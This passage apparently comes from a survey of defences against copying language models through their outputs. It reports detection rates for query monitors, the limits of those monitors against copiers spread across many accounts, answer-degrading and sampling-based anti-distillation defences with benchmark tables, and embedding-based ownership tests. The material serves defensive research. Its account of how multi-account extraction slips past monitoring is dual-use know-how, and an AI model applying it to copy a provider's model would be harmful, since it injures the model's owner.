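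In tests on 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones, the detection method flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch made up entirely of attack queries. It flagged 93.7% of batches when attack queries made up 10% of the batch, and 59.0% when they made up 5%. The method needs recent reference traffic that contains no attempts to copy the model.

Many of the pairings were easier than real chat traffic, because the honest users of a single-task model sent only that task's inputs, such as film reviews. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied the same kind of test to a log of real chatbot conversations. The threshold was meant to give 1% false alarms, but the actual rate was 11.6%. People's interests change from week to week, and groups of honest users often ask about the same thing at once, for instance when homework is due.

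Khilar also developed a better-calibrated detector, with 0.7% false alarms in the same tests. But when simulated honest users ran a standard mathematics test from several accounts, it raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation, because it detects unusual concentration on one subject rather than copying itself. Khilar proves that if honest groups sometimes send queries with the same distribution as a copier's, no test based on queries alone can reliably catch the copier without also flagging those groups.

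### Making the answers less useful

Some defences work even when the queries closely resemble normal use. The simplest is to return less information, such as only the top class from an image classifier. This sometimes makes stolen copies much worse and sometimes has little effect. It can also harm honest users. A clinic, for example, can't pick out doubtful scans to send to a specialist if the service no longer reports its confidence.

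*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defences that shorten, reword or corrupt a language model's answers. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 10,000 prompts, and a smaller student model trained on the altered answers. Removing everything but the final answer cut the student's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4%, but didn't reduce its programming score. The other defences had little effect. With the heaviest rewording, the student scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly more than with no defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones lowered its conversation score only from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

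Jiang measures the harm to honest users by how much the defended model's test scores fall. This measure may understate the harm, because someone learning mathematics wants the working as well as the answer, and no paying customer would accept false answers to almost a third of their questions. The experiment may also underestimate the defences. The student model was already capable before training, so much of its score may not have come from the teacher, and changing the teacher's answers could not remove that part.

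Diao and colleagues propose a defence, Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, that leaves the quality of each answer unchanged. A language model picks each word partly at random, and their method chooses the random numbers according to the subject of the prompt and how many prompts on that subject the account has already sent. Someone with one account still gets independent answers with the usual probabilities. When similar questions come from several accounts, however, the answers rely on the same random numbers, so the combined answers are less varied than usual.

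In the simplest version of their theory, a copier has K accounts and sends T queries from each. The limit on the student's error normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), but with the defence it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, as if the copier had a single account. The table shows the measured effect on students' accuracy.

| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained with the defence |
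|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% |

The defence weakened distillation but did not prevent it, removing between 19% and 44% of what the students gained from the teacher. The set-up favoured the defence, because the prompts included nine rewordings of every question. Diao and colleagues expect less protection when the copying covers many subjects. They also warn that researchers who legitimately test a model from many accounts would get less varied answers, and recommend giving them separate access.

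The defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead changes the style of the answers. The paper cites evidence that students improve at reasoning largely by imitating their teacher's style, which would explain how such a defence could work. However, Jiang found that even extensive rewording of answers did not harm the student, which is a reason for caution.

### Proving ownership afterwards

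An owner who fails to stop the copying may still be able to prove it happened. *CREDIT*, from February 2026, estimates the mutual information between two models' *embeddings*, the internal representations from which they compute their answers. Mutual information measures how much one model's embeddings reveal about the other's. A substitute trained on the victim's answers should share more information with the victim than an independently trained model does.

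Before offering the model to customers, the owner adds a little random noise to its embeddings. This puts an upper limit on the mutual information with any other model:

β = nΔ² / (2σ²)

Here n is the number of inputs, Δ is the most that an embedding can change between neighbouring inputs, and σ is the size of the noise. The owner sets a threshold below β and treats any suspect model above it as a copy. More noise lowers the limit but makes the victim less accurate. In the image experiments, the victim's accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

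On CIFAR-10, the method ranked every copy above every independent model, scoring 100 where guessing would score 50. Four older methods scored between 41 and 80. The paper also proves that the chance of missing a copy shrinks exponentially as the owner tests more inputs. The proof assumes that the copy's mutual information with the victim is above the threshold, an assumption the experiments support.

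The test could be hard to use in a real dispute, because the owner needs the suspect model's embeddings and a rival who sells only the model's answers has no reason to reveal them. The independent models in the experiments also came from entirely different training set-ups, whereas an honest competitor might start from the same public pretrained network as the owner, and its embeddings could resemble the owner's without any copying.
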